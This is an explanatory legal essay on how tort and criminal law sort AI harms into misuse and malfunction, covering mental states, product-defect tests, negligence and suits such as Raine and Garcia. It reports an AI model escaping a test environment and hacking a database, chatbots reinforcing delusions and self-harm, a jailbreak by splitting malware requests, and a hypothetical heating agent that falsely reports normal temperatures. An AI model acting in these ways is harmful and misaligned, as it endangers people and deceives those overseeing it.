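# Misuse or malfunction: how tort and criminal law sort AI harms by intent

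## What separates misuse from malfunction, and which mental states does the law use?

Liability law for AI harms determines who is legally responsible when an AI system contributes to an injury, a financial loss or a crime. Most of it comes from two much older bodies of law. Tort law lets an injured person sue for compensation, and criminal law lets the state punish. Judges and legislators developed both for people and the tools they use, and in both, much depends on what somebody wanted, knew or ought to have noticed. AI systems complicate this because they can plan, write and act, and so can contribute to harm in ways their users never asked for. A court then has to decide whether the user misused a working system, the system malfunctioned, or both.

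### Misuse, malfunction and the mixed case

Misuse is harm caused when a user uses a system for a harmful or forbidden purpose. Malfunction is harm caused when a system behaves in a way its makers and users could legitimately expect it not to. In a mixed case, both the user's aims and the model's own behaviour contribute to the harm. The developer trains the model, the deployer is a business that offers it in a service, and the user instructs it. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

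Policy writers make much the same distinction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, sorts the emerging risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as disruption to labour markets. *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, describes malicious use as someone intentionally using AI to cause harm, and malfunctions as systems failing or operating outside intended parameters. Misuse is slightly broader than malicious use, because a person can use a system for a forbidden purpose without meaning any harm. For example, someone who gets a chatbot to set a relative's insulin dose, against the developer's terms, is misusing it even if they only want to help.

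Some recent incidents are fairly clear examples of misuse or malfunction. Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a hacker who used Anthropic's Claude to steal sensitive Mexican data, which is misuse, and an OpenAI model that in July 2026 escaped from a contained testing environment and hacked another company's online database, which is malfunction. Other cases mix the two. Ramakrishnan describes a chatbot that validates a psychotic user's baseless belief that his mother is conspiring to kill him, after which he kills her. The plaintiff in *First County Bank v. OpenAI*, a California suit from December 2025, makes similar allegations. On those facts, the user did the killing, but the model helped form the aim he acted on.

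Manipulation can fall into either category. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* places it under malicious use, and criminals use AI-generated messages to trick people out of money. But the same chapter describes manipulative effects that nobody planned. Multiple studies found that products optimised for user engagement, including some AI companions, can foster psychological dependence, reinforce harmful beliefs or encourage users to take dangerous actions. The messages that talk a person into something dangerous could look much alike whether a swindler intended the harm or it resulted from a training objective.

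### Whose expectations count

The definition of malfunction leans heavily on the word "legitimately". Somebody has to decide which expectations are legitimate, and the candidates disagree.

Suppose a man gets a chatbot to write malware by splitting the job into small, harmless-looking requests, which still works sometimes, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The chatbot met his expectations, but a safeguard failed by the standard of the developer's published rules, which forbid the output. The owners of the computers he infects would presumably agree with those rules. The event is therefore both misuse by the man and a malfunction of the safeguard.

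The companion app raises the opposite difficulty. If a developer trains the app for engagement and succeeds, the app is doing what its maker wanted, but the parents of a teenager who has become dependent on it will still say that something is wrong with it. A standard based only on the developer's intentions also has the awkward result that a company can reduce how often its model malfunctions by writing down fewer rules.

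Ramakrishnan proposes that clearly wrongful model behaviour should by itself let a jury find negligence, and offers several ways to define such behaviour. A court could ask whether the behaviour would be an intentional tort or a crime if a human had done it, or whether it violates clear and specific safety expectations that society holds. Or it could compare the behaviour with the developer's own specific intentions for the model, including intentions that the developer would be negligent not to have. The comparison would therefore still work if the developer had written nothing down. Ramakrishnan would also accept leaving "clearly wrongful" undefined at first, roughly as American courts did with "defect".

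None of these yardsticks would be enough alone. The comparison with human wrongdoing is the easiest for a jury to apply, but it misses the most ordinary failures. Current systems fabricate information, write flawed code and give misleading advice, and a person who did those things in good faith would usually have committed no crime or intentional tort. Society's expectations cover more of these failures, but they are vague and they change. As it becomes better known that chatbots invent facts, it becomes harder for a user to claim a legitimate expectation that they will not.

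Product law already contains a version of this dispute. Mark Geistfeld, a torts scholar, observes that the Third Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law, defines a malfunction as a departure from the manufacturer's manifest intent, which effectively discards an older test based on what consumers expect. Ramakrishnan would look to society at large rather than to the maker or the consumer, because the person a model hurts is often not its customer. That seems right, since a lock-picking robot could meet a burglar's expectations and still harm the people he robs.

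Misuse and malfunction were easier to tell apart in simpler machines. Shrestha's *Nature, Nurture, or Neither?* uses the standard example of two car accidents. If the steering wheel jams while the owner is driving normally, the manufacturer pays. If the owner drives at reckless speed into another car, the owner cannot blame the manufacturer. Shrestha would keep this scheme for "automated" AI, which follows pre-programmed instructions, but not for "autonomous" AI, which acts on its own judgment and learns from its surroundings. For autonomous systems, a court would instead consider whether the manufacturer or the user had more influence on the decision that caused the damage.

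This distinction no longer separates many cases. Today's leading systems rest on foundation models, which developers train on vast quantities of text. Ramakrishnan explains that these models consist of huge arrays of numbers largely opaque to humans. No programmer wrote the behaviour line by line, so nearly everything such a model does falls on the autonomous side. Shrestha's balancing test would then govern almost every case, and courts would have to apply it without a blueprint to compare the machine against.

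### The ladder of mental states

Classifying the system's behaviour does not settle who is liable. Courts also classify the people around the system, by state of mind, and the usual American reference is the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes on which many states have drawn. New Hampshire, for one, enacted the same four culpable states in nearly the same words, as the New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability* shows. Lawyers call the mental state that a crime requires its *mens rea*. From most to least blameworthy, with a driver at the wheel each time, the rungs are these:

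- Purpose: causing the result is the person's conscious object. A driver steers straight at a neighbour he hates, because he wants to hit him.
- Knowledge: the person is aware that the result is practically certain. A getaway driver would prefer a clear road, but sees a pedestrian in his path and drives on.
- Recklessness: the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A driver who knows that his brakes are failing takes the car down a steep street as school lets out.
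- Negligence: the person should be aware of such a risk and is not. A driver reverses out of a garage without a glance behind and never notices the child on the pavement.
- No fault: the person's state of mind is irrelevant. A driver gets a parking fine although he honestly believed that he had paid until six.

The examples of the neighbour and the getaway driver come from Justice Elena Kagan's opinion in *Borden v. United States* (2021), which FindLaw reproduces. Kagan used them to distinguish purpose and knowledge from recklessness, because both drivers, unlike a reckless driver, direct the car at a particular person.

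Under the *Model Penal Code*, a more culpable mental state always satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one, so a prosecutor who must prove recklessness can do so by proving purpose. If a statute names no mental state, recklessness is the minimum. The required state must cover every material element of the offence, meaning each act, circumstance or result that makes up the crime. A person counts as knowing a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe that it does not. A company that strongly suspects what a customer is doing with its model may therefore be treated as knowing it, even without proof.

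The widest gap on the ladder is between recklessness, which depends on what the person was aware of, and negligence, which depends on what a reasonable person would have noticed. That difference decided whether a conviction stood in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023, also on FindLaw). Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, some of which imagined her death. Colorado convicted him because a reasonable person would find the messages threatening. The Supreme Court set the judgment aside, holding that the First Amendment requires proof that he at least consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would read his words as threats. Like Counterman's messages, the transcript of a user's conversation with a chatbot shows what the user typed, but a court has to infer what the user understood.

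Criminal negligence is also a more serious failing than civil negligence. The *Model Penal Code* requires a "gross deviation" from reasonable care, whereas a civil claimant only has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Criminal law mostly limits liability without fault to minor violations, while tort law uses it much more freely.

### What each body of law must prove

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law*, a product liability claimant generally has to prove that a commercial seller sold a product, that the product was already defective when sold, and that the defect caused an injury, but not that the seller was careless. In negligence, the claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of reasonable care and caused the injury by breaching it. For an intentional tort such as battery, the claimant must prove a wrongful act and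 intent. The Third Restatement, as reprinted by the legal-education publisher CALI, defines intent as purpose or knowledge that a result is substantially certain. All three are civil claims, which the claimant wins by showing that the case is more likely true than not, and the usual remedy is damages, which is money to compensate for the loss. In criminal law, the state must prove a forbidden act and the required mental state beyond reasonable doubt, and the result is punishment, commonly a fine or imprisonment.

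Because the standards differ, the same facts can fail as a prosecution and succeed as a lawsuit. American law has also not fully settled which of these claims an injured person can bring against an AI developer. In Ramakrishnan's assessment, negligence is the only tort that clearly applies under existing law, because no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service.

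### Why the AI system cannot be the defendant

The mental states the law uses are those of a person, and an AI system is not a legal person. Most legal systems distinguish subjects, which hold rights and duties, from objects, which do not. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, surveyed the law as of 2025 and found that AI systems were treated as objects wherever legislatures or courts had ruled. Companies, however, are legal subjects. The *Model Penal Code* defines "person" to include corporations where relevant, so a prosecutor can charge an AI developer with a crime but cannot charge its model.

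When an object or animal causes damage, courts look for a person responsible for it. If a dog bites someone, its owner pays. Apparent exceptions also follow this rule. In *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), the wine was the named defendant, but this form of action let the court decide who was entitled to possess the casks.

The parties to a case may dispute who was responsible for the harm. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case about harm from a chatbot, the plaintiff blamed the company. Alexander and colleagues read the company's motion to dismiss as implying that the user was responsible. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so there will be no final judgment on the question. Some scholars speak of a "responsibility gap" because a general-purpose model can act in ways that neither its developer nor its user intended or foresaw. The usual reasons for making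 a dog's owner pay for a bite look weaker in that situation, since the owner knows that dogs bite.

Alexander and colleagues suggest legal personhood for some hypothetical, far more humanlike systems, because the law might otherwise become incoherent. But they conclude that for the kind of systems available in 2025, personhood would create more confusion than it removed. So if an agent's log contains a sentence that reads like a plan to hurt somebody, a court may treat it as evidence of what the developer built or what the user asked for, but not as a defendant's mental state, because the agent is not a defendant.

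### The heating case

A landlord gives an AI agent control of the heating in an apartment building. An agent is a system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. The developer trained the agent's underlying model, and a separate company, the deployer, sells the agent as a building-management service. One winter, the agent cuts the heating to a tenant's apartment, and the tenant suffers hypothermia and a loss of $200,000. Versions of this case differ in what the landlord wanted and what the agent did in response.

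- Version A: the landlord orders the agent to cut the heating in order to drive the tenant out. The agent complies.
- Version B: the landlord asks only for lower bills. The agent cuts the heating and reports normal temperatures.
- Version C: the landlord tells the agent to get the tenant out by any means. The agent chooses to cut the heating.

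## When does product liability treat a model's behaviour as a defect?

Product liability does not require proof of carelessness, so the tenant's claim in the heating case would depend on whether the agent was defective. But "defective" has several meanings, which courts developed for physical goods such as bottles and cars.

### What counts as a defect

Section 2 of the Third Restatement recognises defects of manufacture, design and warning. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, however much care the maker took. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline fracture in the glass. The next bottle off the line is probably fine. A design defect affects every bottle because it lies in the intended design itself. A product has this kind of defect if a reasonable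 alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A product has a warning defect if it lacks reasonable instructions or warnings about foreseeable risks.

Manufacturing defects, such as a crack in a single bottle, should be rare in AI models because every customer of a given version normally gets the same weights (the numbers that make up the model). A corrupted file might be one example. Plaintiffs in the chatbot suits mostly allege defects of design and warning.

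Courts have two main tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, and much depends on whether a safer design was feasible. Sharkey recounts that the Second Restatement adopted the consumer-expectations test in 1965, when most cases concerned manufacturing defects, and that courts turned to the risk-utility test as plaintiffs began to challenge whole designs. The Third Restatement went further and required the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design. Few courts have adopted that requirement, but a majority now use some form of the risk-utility test.

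California, where most of the ChatGPT cases are pending, keeps both tests. Its Supreme Court held in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) that the consumer test applies only where everyday experience gives jurors an idea of how safe the product should be. Whether chatbots meet that condition is debatable. Most people know roughly what a chatbot does, but few know what to expect from one after months of conversation with a depressed teenager.

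Ramakrishnan reproduces California's standard jury instruction for the risk-utility test. The plaintiff must prove that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The defendant must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider the gravity and likelihood of the harm, and the feasibility, cost and disadvantages of a safer design. This burden on the defendant matters a great deal for AI, because the developer is usually the only party that can retrain the model and measure what a safer version would have cost. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), a law firm's guide for defendants, predicts that design claims will depend on evidence of feasible alternatives. If so, plaintiffs are better off in California than in a state where they must supply that evidence.

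### When the accident is evidence enough

Section 3 of the Third Restatement helps a plaintiff who knows that a product failed but not why. A court may infer a defect, without proof of a specific one, if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a product defect and was not solely the result of other causes. If a new kettle explodes the first time its owner switches it on, the owner does not have to find the faulty part. The rule seems to suit foundation models well, since nobody can point to the particular weights that produced a bad answer.

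The defect must have existed when the company sold or distributed the product, but developers keep updating the models they host, and a chatbot with memory responds to months of a user's messages. Before relying on the inference, a plaintiff may therefore need to establish which version was running and what the user had told it.

Geistfeld's more basic objection is that the rule would impose liability too broadly. (The American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements, has made Geistfeld the reporter, or principal drafter, for its project on civil liability for AI.) The Third Restatement defines a malfunction as a departure from the manufacturer's manifest intent. An airbag's manufacturer intends it to inflate in response to certain physical triggers, so an airbag that does this has not malfunctioned, even if a passenger is still hurt. But AI developers typically express safety measures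 as goals, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". Every crash or harmful output then departs from manifest intent, no matter how good the design was or how unavoidable the failure. The developer would be strictly liable for anything short of perfection, which Geistfeld calls a "perfection tax" on safety measures.

Suppose a developer adds a filter that blocks 99 of every 100 dangerous answers. The one that gets through counts as a malfunction because it departs from the filter's stated goal. A rival developer with no filter lets through all 100, but none counts as a malfunction because none departs from what the rival set out to do. A plaintiff could still challenge the rival's design under the risk-utility test, but that claim is harder to prove.

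Geistfeld proposes returning to the consumer-expectations test. Under that test, a safeguard would malfunction only if it performed more dangerously than consumers would expect, and consumers adequately warned about the remaining dangers expect some danger.

If courts read "manifest intent" literally, Geistfeld is right about the result. But Section 3 is less vulnerable than that suggests, because the plaintiff must also show that the accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect. One miss by a filter that everybody knows is imperfect may not qualify. Geistfeld's solution also disadvantages people who never bought the product or saw the warning. Ramakrishnan cites *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), in which victims of the Oklahoma City bombing sued a fertiliser manufacturer. The court rejected the claim because they could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than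 a farmer would expect. An AI developer could likewise warn its customers that its agent occasionally injures strangers, and then argue that they expected such injuries. Judging products by society's expectations, as Ramakrishnan prefers, would avoid this problem and is arguably already the European approach.

### How misuse enters

A manufacturer cannot defeat a product claim simply by showing that somebody misused the product. A court must first decide whether the misuse was foreseeable, because a design must address the risks of foreseeable misuse. People stand on chairs to change light bulbs, so a chair should be strong enough to stand on, but its maker does not have to design for someone who climbs the slats of its back like a ladder. Where a manufacturer cannot reasonably design a foreseeable risk away, it may still have to warn about it.

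Misuse can also affect causation and damages. In California, a manufacturer has a complete defence if it proves that the misuse was so extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable and should count as the sole cause of the harm. A user's crime can be a superseding cause, which relieves an earlier careless party of liability, but that question belongs mainly to negligence. If the product was defective and the injured person misused it in a foreseeable way, most states let the jury reduce the damages to reflect that person's share of the fault.

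Sharkey relies on *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019) to suggest that a developer's duties may extend to what other people do with a product after the sale. In that case, the Supreme Court held that a turbine manufacturer could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that others added later. Sharkey suggests that the developer of an image generator might similarly have to warn or build safeguards once it learns that users are fine-tuning the generator on child sexual abuse material. That goes well beyond *DeVries*, a maritime case about equipment that needed the dangerous part in order to work, because an image generator does not need illegal training data. The developer may well have a duty to build safeguards, but the argument for that duty has to rest on ordinary foreseeability.

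Foreseeability is difficult to apply to a general-purpose model because the model has no single purpose. A chair does, so it is fairly easy to say when somebody is misusing it and which misuses to expect. With a model, the result depends on how broadly a court describes the misuse. Nearly all misuse is foreseeable if described broadly, since developers know that some users will ask about fraud, weapons and self-harm, and publish policies forbidding it, but hardly any is foreseeable if described narrowly. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Design-defect law has usually taken the broader view, since a chair-maker does not need to know who will stand on the chair or why.

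On the broader view, foreseeability excludes very little, and most of the argument is about whether the developer could have prevented the misuse without an unreasonable burden. That can also be hard to decide. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that could fine-tune an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, to stop people using it to cause a pandemic. Doing so would also make the model less useful for legitimate biological research, a trade-off that does not usually arise with a simpler safety fix such as thickening a chair's legs.

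Some of the most important precautions are not part of the design. Ramakrishnan points out that pre-training, the central step in building a foundation model, is an automated search that finds the weights rather than designing them. A system prompt that tells the model to please the user is a design choice, but the developer's main failing may be that it tested too little or employed too few people to review suspicious accounts. A jury that has to consider "alternative designs" could easily overlook this. Sharkey has argued elsewhere that plaintiffs can cite choices about training data and testing to support a product claim. Ramakrishnan accepts this but thinks the product framework will sometimes distort their significance.

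A plaintiff can compare two versions of a model without explaining why either gave a particular answer. Such an explanation may not be available, because no line of code corresponds to the harmful output. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that "we have no idea, at a specific or precise level" why a generative system makes the choices it does. But if one version of a model encourages delusions in 5% of test conversations and another does so in 1%, the comparison is evidence that a safer design was feasible, even if nobody understands either version's weights.

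### The misuse defence in Raine

*Raine v. OpenAI* is a good test of these rules because OpenAI has pleaded nearly every kind of misuse. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his family sued that August. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that the complaint describes his death as "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" and not a glitch. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam, while ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that the family relies on the consumer-expectations test. They argue that ChatGPT worked largely as OpenAI had designed it to, but was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect.

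In its November 2025 answer, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes, OpenAI attributed the harm to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". It pointed out that its terms of use prohibited asking for advice about self-harm and told users not to rely on the output as a sole source of truth. It also denied that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had reported suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it.

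Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The family also alleges that OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model Adam used, without full testing, and that the company had changed its guidelines to allow conversations about self-harm.

"Unforeseeable use" is the only one of the five descriptions in OpenAI's filing that could defeat the claim outright, and it looks like the weakest. A company that forbids users to ask about self-harm has evidently foreseen that some of them will. If the monitoring system did flag Adam's messages more than 200 times, OpenAI had also built something to detect this particular use. The terms of use are unlikely to help OpenAI much, because under section 18 of the Third Restatement, disclaimers and similar contract terms do not bar an otherwise valid product claim for injury to a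 person.

The causation argument is stronger. A long history of suicidal thoughts makes it harder to prove that ChatGPT caused the harm, and 100 referrals to help are evidence that some safeguard was working. But the referrals are also compatible with the family's case, since a chatbot can recommend a crisis line in one message and encourage the user's plans in the next. A jury would have to read the full conversations to decide between these accounts.

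### Is a chatbot a product?

None of this would help the Raines' strict liability claims if a court decided that ChatGPT was a service rather than a product. The leading ruling on the question is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide following long conversations with characters on its app. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed the product claims to go ahead.

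Florida had no settled definition of a product. Courts generally decline to treat ideas and words as products, and had rejected claims over deaths that plaintiffs blamed on Dungeons & Dragons and violent video games. But a Florida trial court had treated Lyft's app as a product in a case where the app's design allegedly distracted a driver. Conway held that the Character.AI app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included the lack of an age check or any way to exclude indecent content, and characters that imitated human mannerisms. Conway reasoned that these design choices had made the harmful conversations possible.

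This distinction is hard to maintain, because a chatbot's human mannerisms consist largely of words. A lawyer can also turn almost any complaint about what a chatbot said into one about the design that allowed it. Conway also left open the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, and was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech.

*Garcia* also matters to developers that supply models to other businesses. Conway allowed the claim that Google was liable as a component manufacturer, because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed the underlying technology and helped integrate it into the app. On that reasoning, the developer in the heating case could not avoid liability merely because a separate company sold the finished agent.

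Lawyers disagree about how much *Garcia* settled. Ramakrishnan reads it as holding that such chatbots are products, while Arnold & Porter say the question remained open. The text of the order supports Ramakrishnan, with the qualification about ideas and expressions. But it was a preliminary ruling by one trial judge that does not bind other courts, and the January 2026 settlement ended the case before anyone could test the ruling at trial or on appeal.

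The next large group of cases is in California, where Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition in February 2026 to coordinate twelve suits against OpenAI, including *Raine*, under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The plaintiffs who petitioned allege that ChatGPT fostered dependence through features such as persistent memory, human mannerisms and heightened sycophancy, and their petition also cites California's assisted-suicide statute. OpenAI supported coordination and the Raine family opposed it. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) paused the cases, including any challenges to the pleadings, until a coordination judge took over, so it did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective. OpenAI has since reported that the plaintiffs' lawyers intend to file new cases.

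Despite the title of the proceeding, OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings, as the National Law Review points out. California precedent offers support to both sides. In 2023, a state trial judge held that social media platforms were not products, but allowed negligence claims against them to proceed. A federal court in California instead considered the platforms' features individually and allowed product claims over some of them. Plaintiffs may not need to show that ChatGPT is a product, however. According to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026 for designing addictive features that harmed young users.

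Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself, and both estates have sued. The executor of Adams's estate brought *First County Bank*, one of the twelve coordinated cases. Soelberg's estate sued in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his paranoia. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the federal case while the state case went ahead. The ruling was procedural, but the reasons reported in Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* bear on what a defect is. Whether the model caused Adams's death by encouraging delusions is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's that way. The duty to warn may also differ, because it depends on what OpenAI knew or should have known about each risk. The same conversations could therefore support one estate's claim and not the other's.

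In a newer suit, described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then gave her a personalised plan to murder him. Using a chatbot to plan a murder is clearly misuse. But if the model helped to create the wish to kill, the misuse was partly a result of the alleged defect, and OpenAI could not easily treat it as an independent cause.

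In Florida, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the Florida State University shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports the company's arguments that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information. The distinction in *Garcia* may favour OpenAI here, because a factual answer to a gunman's question looks much more like an idea or expression within the app than a missing age check does.

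### Harm without a sale

Even if every model were a product, product liability would cover only those that a company sells or distributes commercially. Ramakrishnan describes several ways a model could do harm without being commercially distributed. An insider might steal a poorly guarded model and use it to kill people. A developer might lend an unreleased model to an outside tester without noticing that a criminal had infiltrated the tester's organisation. A developer might also use a model internally as a sales agent that talks to strangers on message boards, and the model might persuade one of them to attack his brother. None of the victims would have a product liability claim. The OpenAI model that escaped from a test environment in July 2026 was also in internal use, so the company whose database it hacked would face the same obstacle.

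Openly releasing a model's weights is a borderline case. A court could call it commercial distribution if the developer gives the weights away to promote the rest of its business. Product liability almost certainly does not apply if the developer has no commercial motive.

Courts could extend the rules to cover these situations, but Ramakrishnan warns of side effects. Product liability reaches everyone in the chain of distribution, so if it covered free releases, a hobbyist who downloaded a defective model and put it in a small public app could be strictly liable for the injuries it caused. Ramakrishnan would leave the gaps to negligence, which does not require a sale.

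This limit can also produce arbitrary results. Suppose a developer uses an internal model to watch for misuse of its public chatbots, and the model misses a cyberattack in progress. The victims can bring a product claim if the monitor counts as a component of the chatbot, but not if it is a separate system that the developer never sold. Their losses are the same either way, and they cannot know how the developer has arranged its servers.

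### Applying the rules to the heating case

The tenant never bought the agent, but American courts have long allowed bystanders to bring product claims. The deployer will argue that it sells a building-management service. Sharkey explains that courts created the exception for services with professionals such as doctors and accountants in mind, whose work depends on human judgment. No human exercised judgment over this apartment's heating. The tenant also has an advantage over the plaintiff in *Garcia*, because the harm came from a cold apartment rather than from anything the agent said. If a court accepts the agent as a product, the claim depends on the version.

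In version A, the agent does exactly what the landlord orders, so the claim fails the consumer test if the court looks only at the landlord's expectations. The risk-utility test is more promising. Landlords have long cut off heating to force tenants out, so the misuse is foreseeable, and the deployer could have set a minimum winter temperature for occupied apartments at little cost. The deployer's best reply is that an ordinary thermostat would also have let the landlord turn down the heat, and nobody considers thermostats defective for that. This reply is less convincing if the landlord typed out the reason for the order, because the agent then had information that a thermostat never has, and a design that ignores it is harder to defend. The claim is weaker against the developer, whose general-purpose model may have had no settings specific to heating.

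Version B, in which the agent cuts the heating unasked, gives the tenant the strongest product claim. No one misused the agent, and heating controls do not ordinarily leave an occupied apartment freezing while showing a normal temperature unless something is wrong with them. The tenant can rely on section 3 without explaining why the model did it, but must address other possible causes. If a broken sensor supplied the false readings, the defect may lie in the sensor, and the agent may have accurately relayed what it received. The perfection tax is a minor concern here, because a landlord who has read a warning that the agent sometimes makes mistakes would still not expect it to switch off a tenant's heating and report a normal temperature.

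In version B, the tenant would have no product liability claim if the developer owned the building and ran the agent itself, without selling it to anyone. The harm from the cold would be the same, but the tenant would have to sue in negligence.

In version C, the landlord's order to get the tenant out by any means does not automatically defeat an inference of defect, because section 3 excludes only accidents that are *solely* the result of other causes. The tenant would have more trouble showing that the accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect. "By any means" could cover cutting the heating, so the deployer can say that the agent followed its instructions. The tenant would do better to argue that the design was defective because it let the agent choose an unlawful and dangerous method when it could have proposed a lawful one or asked the landlord to confirm. Warnings would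 add little, since a note that the agent may be harsh is unlikely to deter a landlord who wants the tenant gone by any means. If the design claim succeeds, the court still has to decide how much of the $200,000 each party pays, because the landlord also contributed to the harm.

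## What care does a developer owe against users who mean harm?

A claimant in negligence must prove that somebody was careless, but need not show that there was a sale or that a chatbot counts as a product. If a user caused the harm deliberately, the developer will argue that it is not responsible for other people's crimes. American courts accept that argument less often than one might expect. In the current suits against OpenAI, much depends on what the company knew about the particular user.

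### The parts of a negligence claim

Under section 7 of the Third Restatement's volume on physical and emotional harm, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes a duty of reasonable care. A judge decides whether the duty exists and can rule it out for a whole class of cases for policy reasons. The jury usually decides whether the defendant breached the duty.

The claimant must also prove causation, and the basic test is whether the injury would have happened without the developer's carelessness. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* notes that California juries consider whether the carelessness was a substantial factor in the harm. Carelessness that made no difference will normally fail that test too.

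Finally, the harm must fall within the scope of liability, which older cases call proximate cause. A careless person is liable only for the kinds of harm whose risk made the conduct careless. In one of the Restatement's examples, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. The hunter was careless because the child might have shot somebody, so he is not liable for the broken toe.

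### What a precaution is worth

Lawyers often explain breach with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody on board and sank. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Omitting a precaution is careless if B is less than P times L.

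In the heating case, suppose the developer could make the agent ask the landlord to confirm before it cuts the heating to an occupied apartment. Across all the buildings the agent manages, this step would cost $60,000 a year and prevent an average of 0.4 injuries a year, each with a loss of $200,000.

- Burden: $60,000
- Expected saving: 0.4 × $200,000 = $80,000

The step costs less than it saves, so the developer breaches its duty of care by omitting it. Omitting it would not be a breach if the step prevented fewer than 0.3 injuries a year. The same calculation applies to a deployer that could have added the step itself.

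The figure of 0.4 includes only the injuries that the confirmation step would prevent. It excludes injuries to tenants whose landlords want them to freeze, because those landlords would confirm the order. The figure also depends on which precautions are already in place. If the agent already had a minimum temperature setting that prevented 0.35 of those injuries, the confirmation step would prevent only the other 0.05. That is worth $10,000 a year, and omitting the step would no longer be a breach.

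Juries rarely see numbers this clear, and usually only the developer has the data to estimate them. With a general-purpose model, the burden also includes any loss to honest users, such as the programmer in Ramakrishnan's example who asks for code that could injure a third party but will probably put it to good use.

Some scholars think the formula fails for AI. Ramakrishnan quotes Gabriel Weil, who argues that negligence has "no purchase" on behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent, because a court can identify no reasonable precaution. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless. This seems right in principle, since a company that cannot make an agent safe can still keep it off the market. But a jury would then have to weigh all of a model's benefits against all its risks, which is much harder than estimating the cost of a confirmation step.

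### Answering for somebody else's wrongdoing

Under section 19 of the same Restatement volume, conduct can be careless because it "foreseeably combines with or permits the improper conduct" of someone else. If a driver leaves a van running outside a bar with the keys in it, and a drunk thief steals it and runs over a pedestrian, the driver may be liable to the pedestrian. The thief's crime does not excuse the driver, because the risk of theft and bad driving made it careless to leave the keys.

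The law treats failing to intervene differently from helping, so a passer-by who sees a stranger loading a gun has no general duty to call the police. Plaintiffs therefore say that a developer helped the user, while the developer says that it only failed to stop him. Both descriptions can be accurate for a chatbot, because answering a question is an act and failing to alert anyone to the conversation is an omission.

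Under the old doctrine of negligent entrustment, anyone who supplies a thing can be liable for injuries the recipient causes with it if they knew or had reason to know that the recipient was likely to use it dangerously. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), the Florida Supreme Court held that a woman could sue K-Mart for selling a rifle to her visibly drunk former boyfriend, who then shot her. A court might refuse to extend the rule to chatbots because an account is not a physical object. But a company that hosts a chatbot can close an account at any time, whereas K-Mart could not take the rifle back once the man had left.

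A duty to warn usually requires a special relationship. The leading case is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify, and he later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

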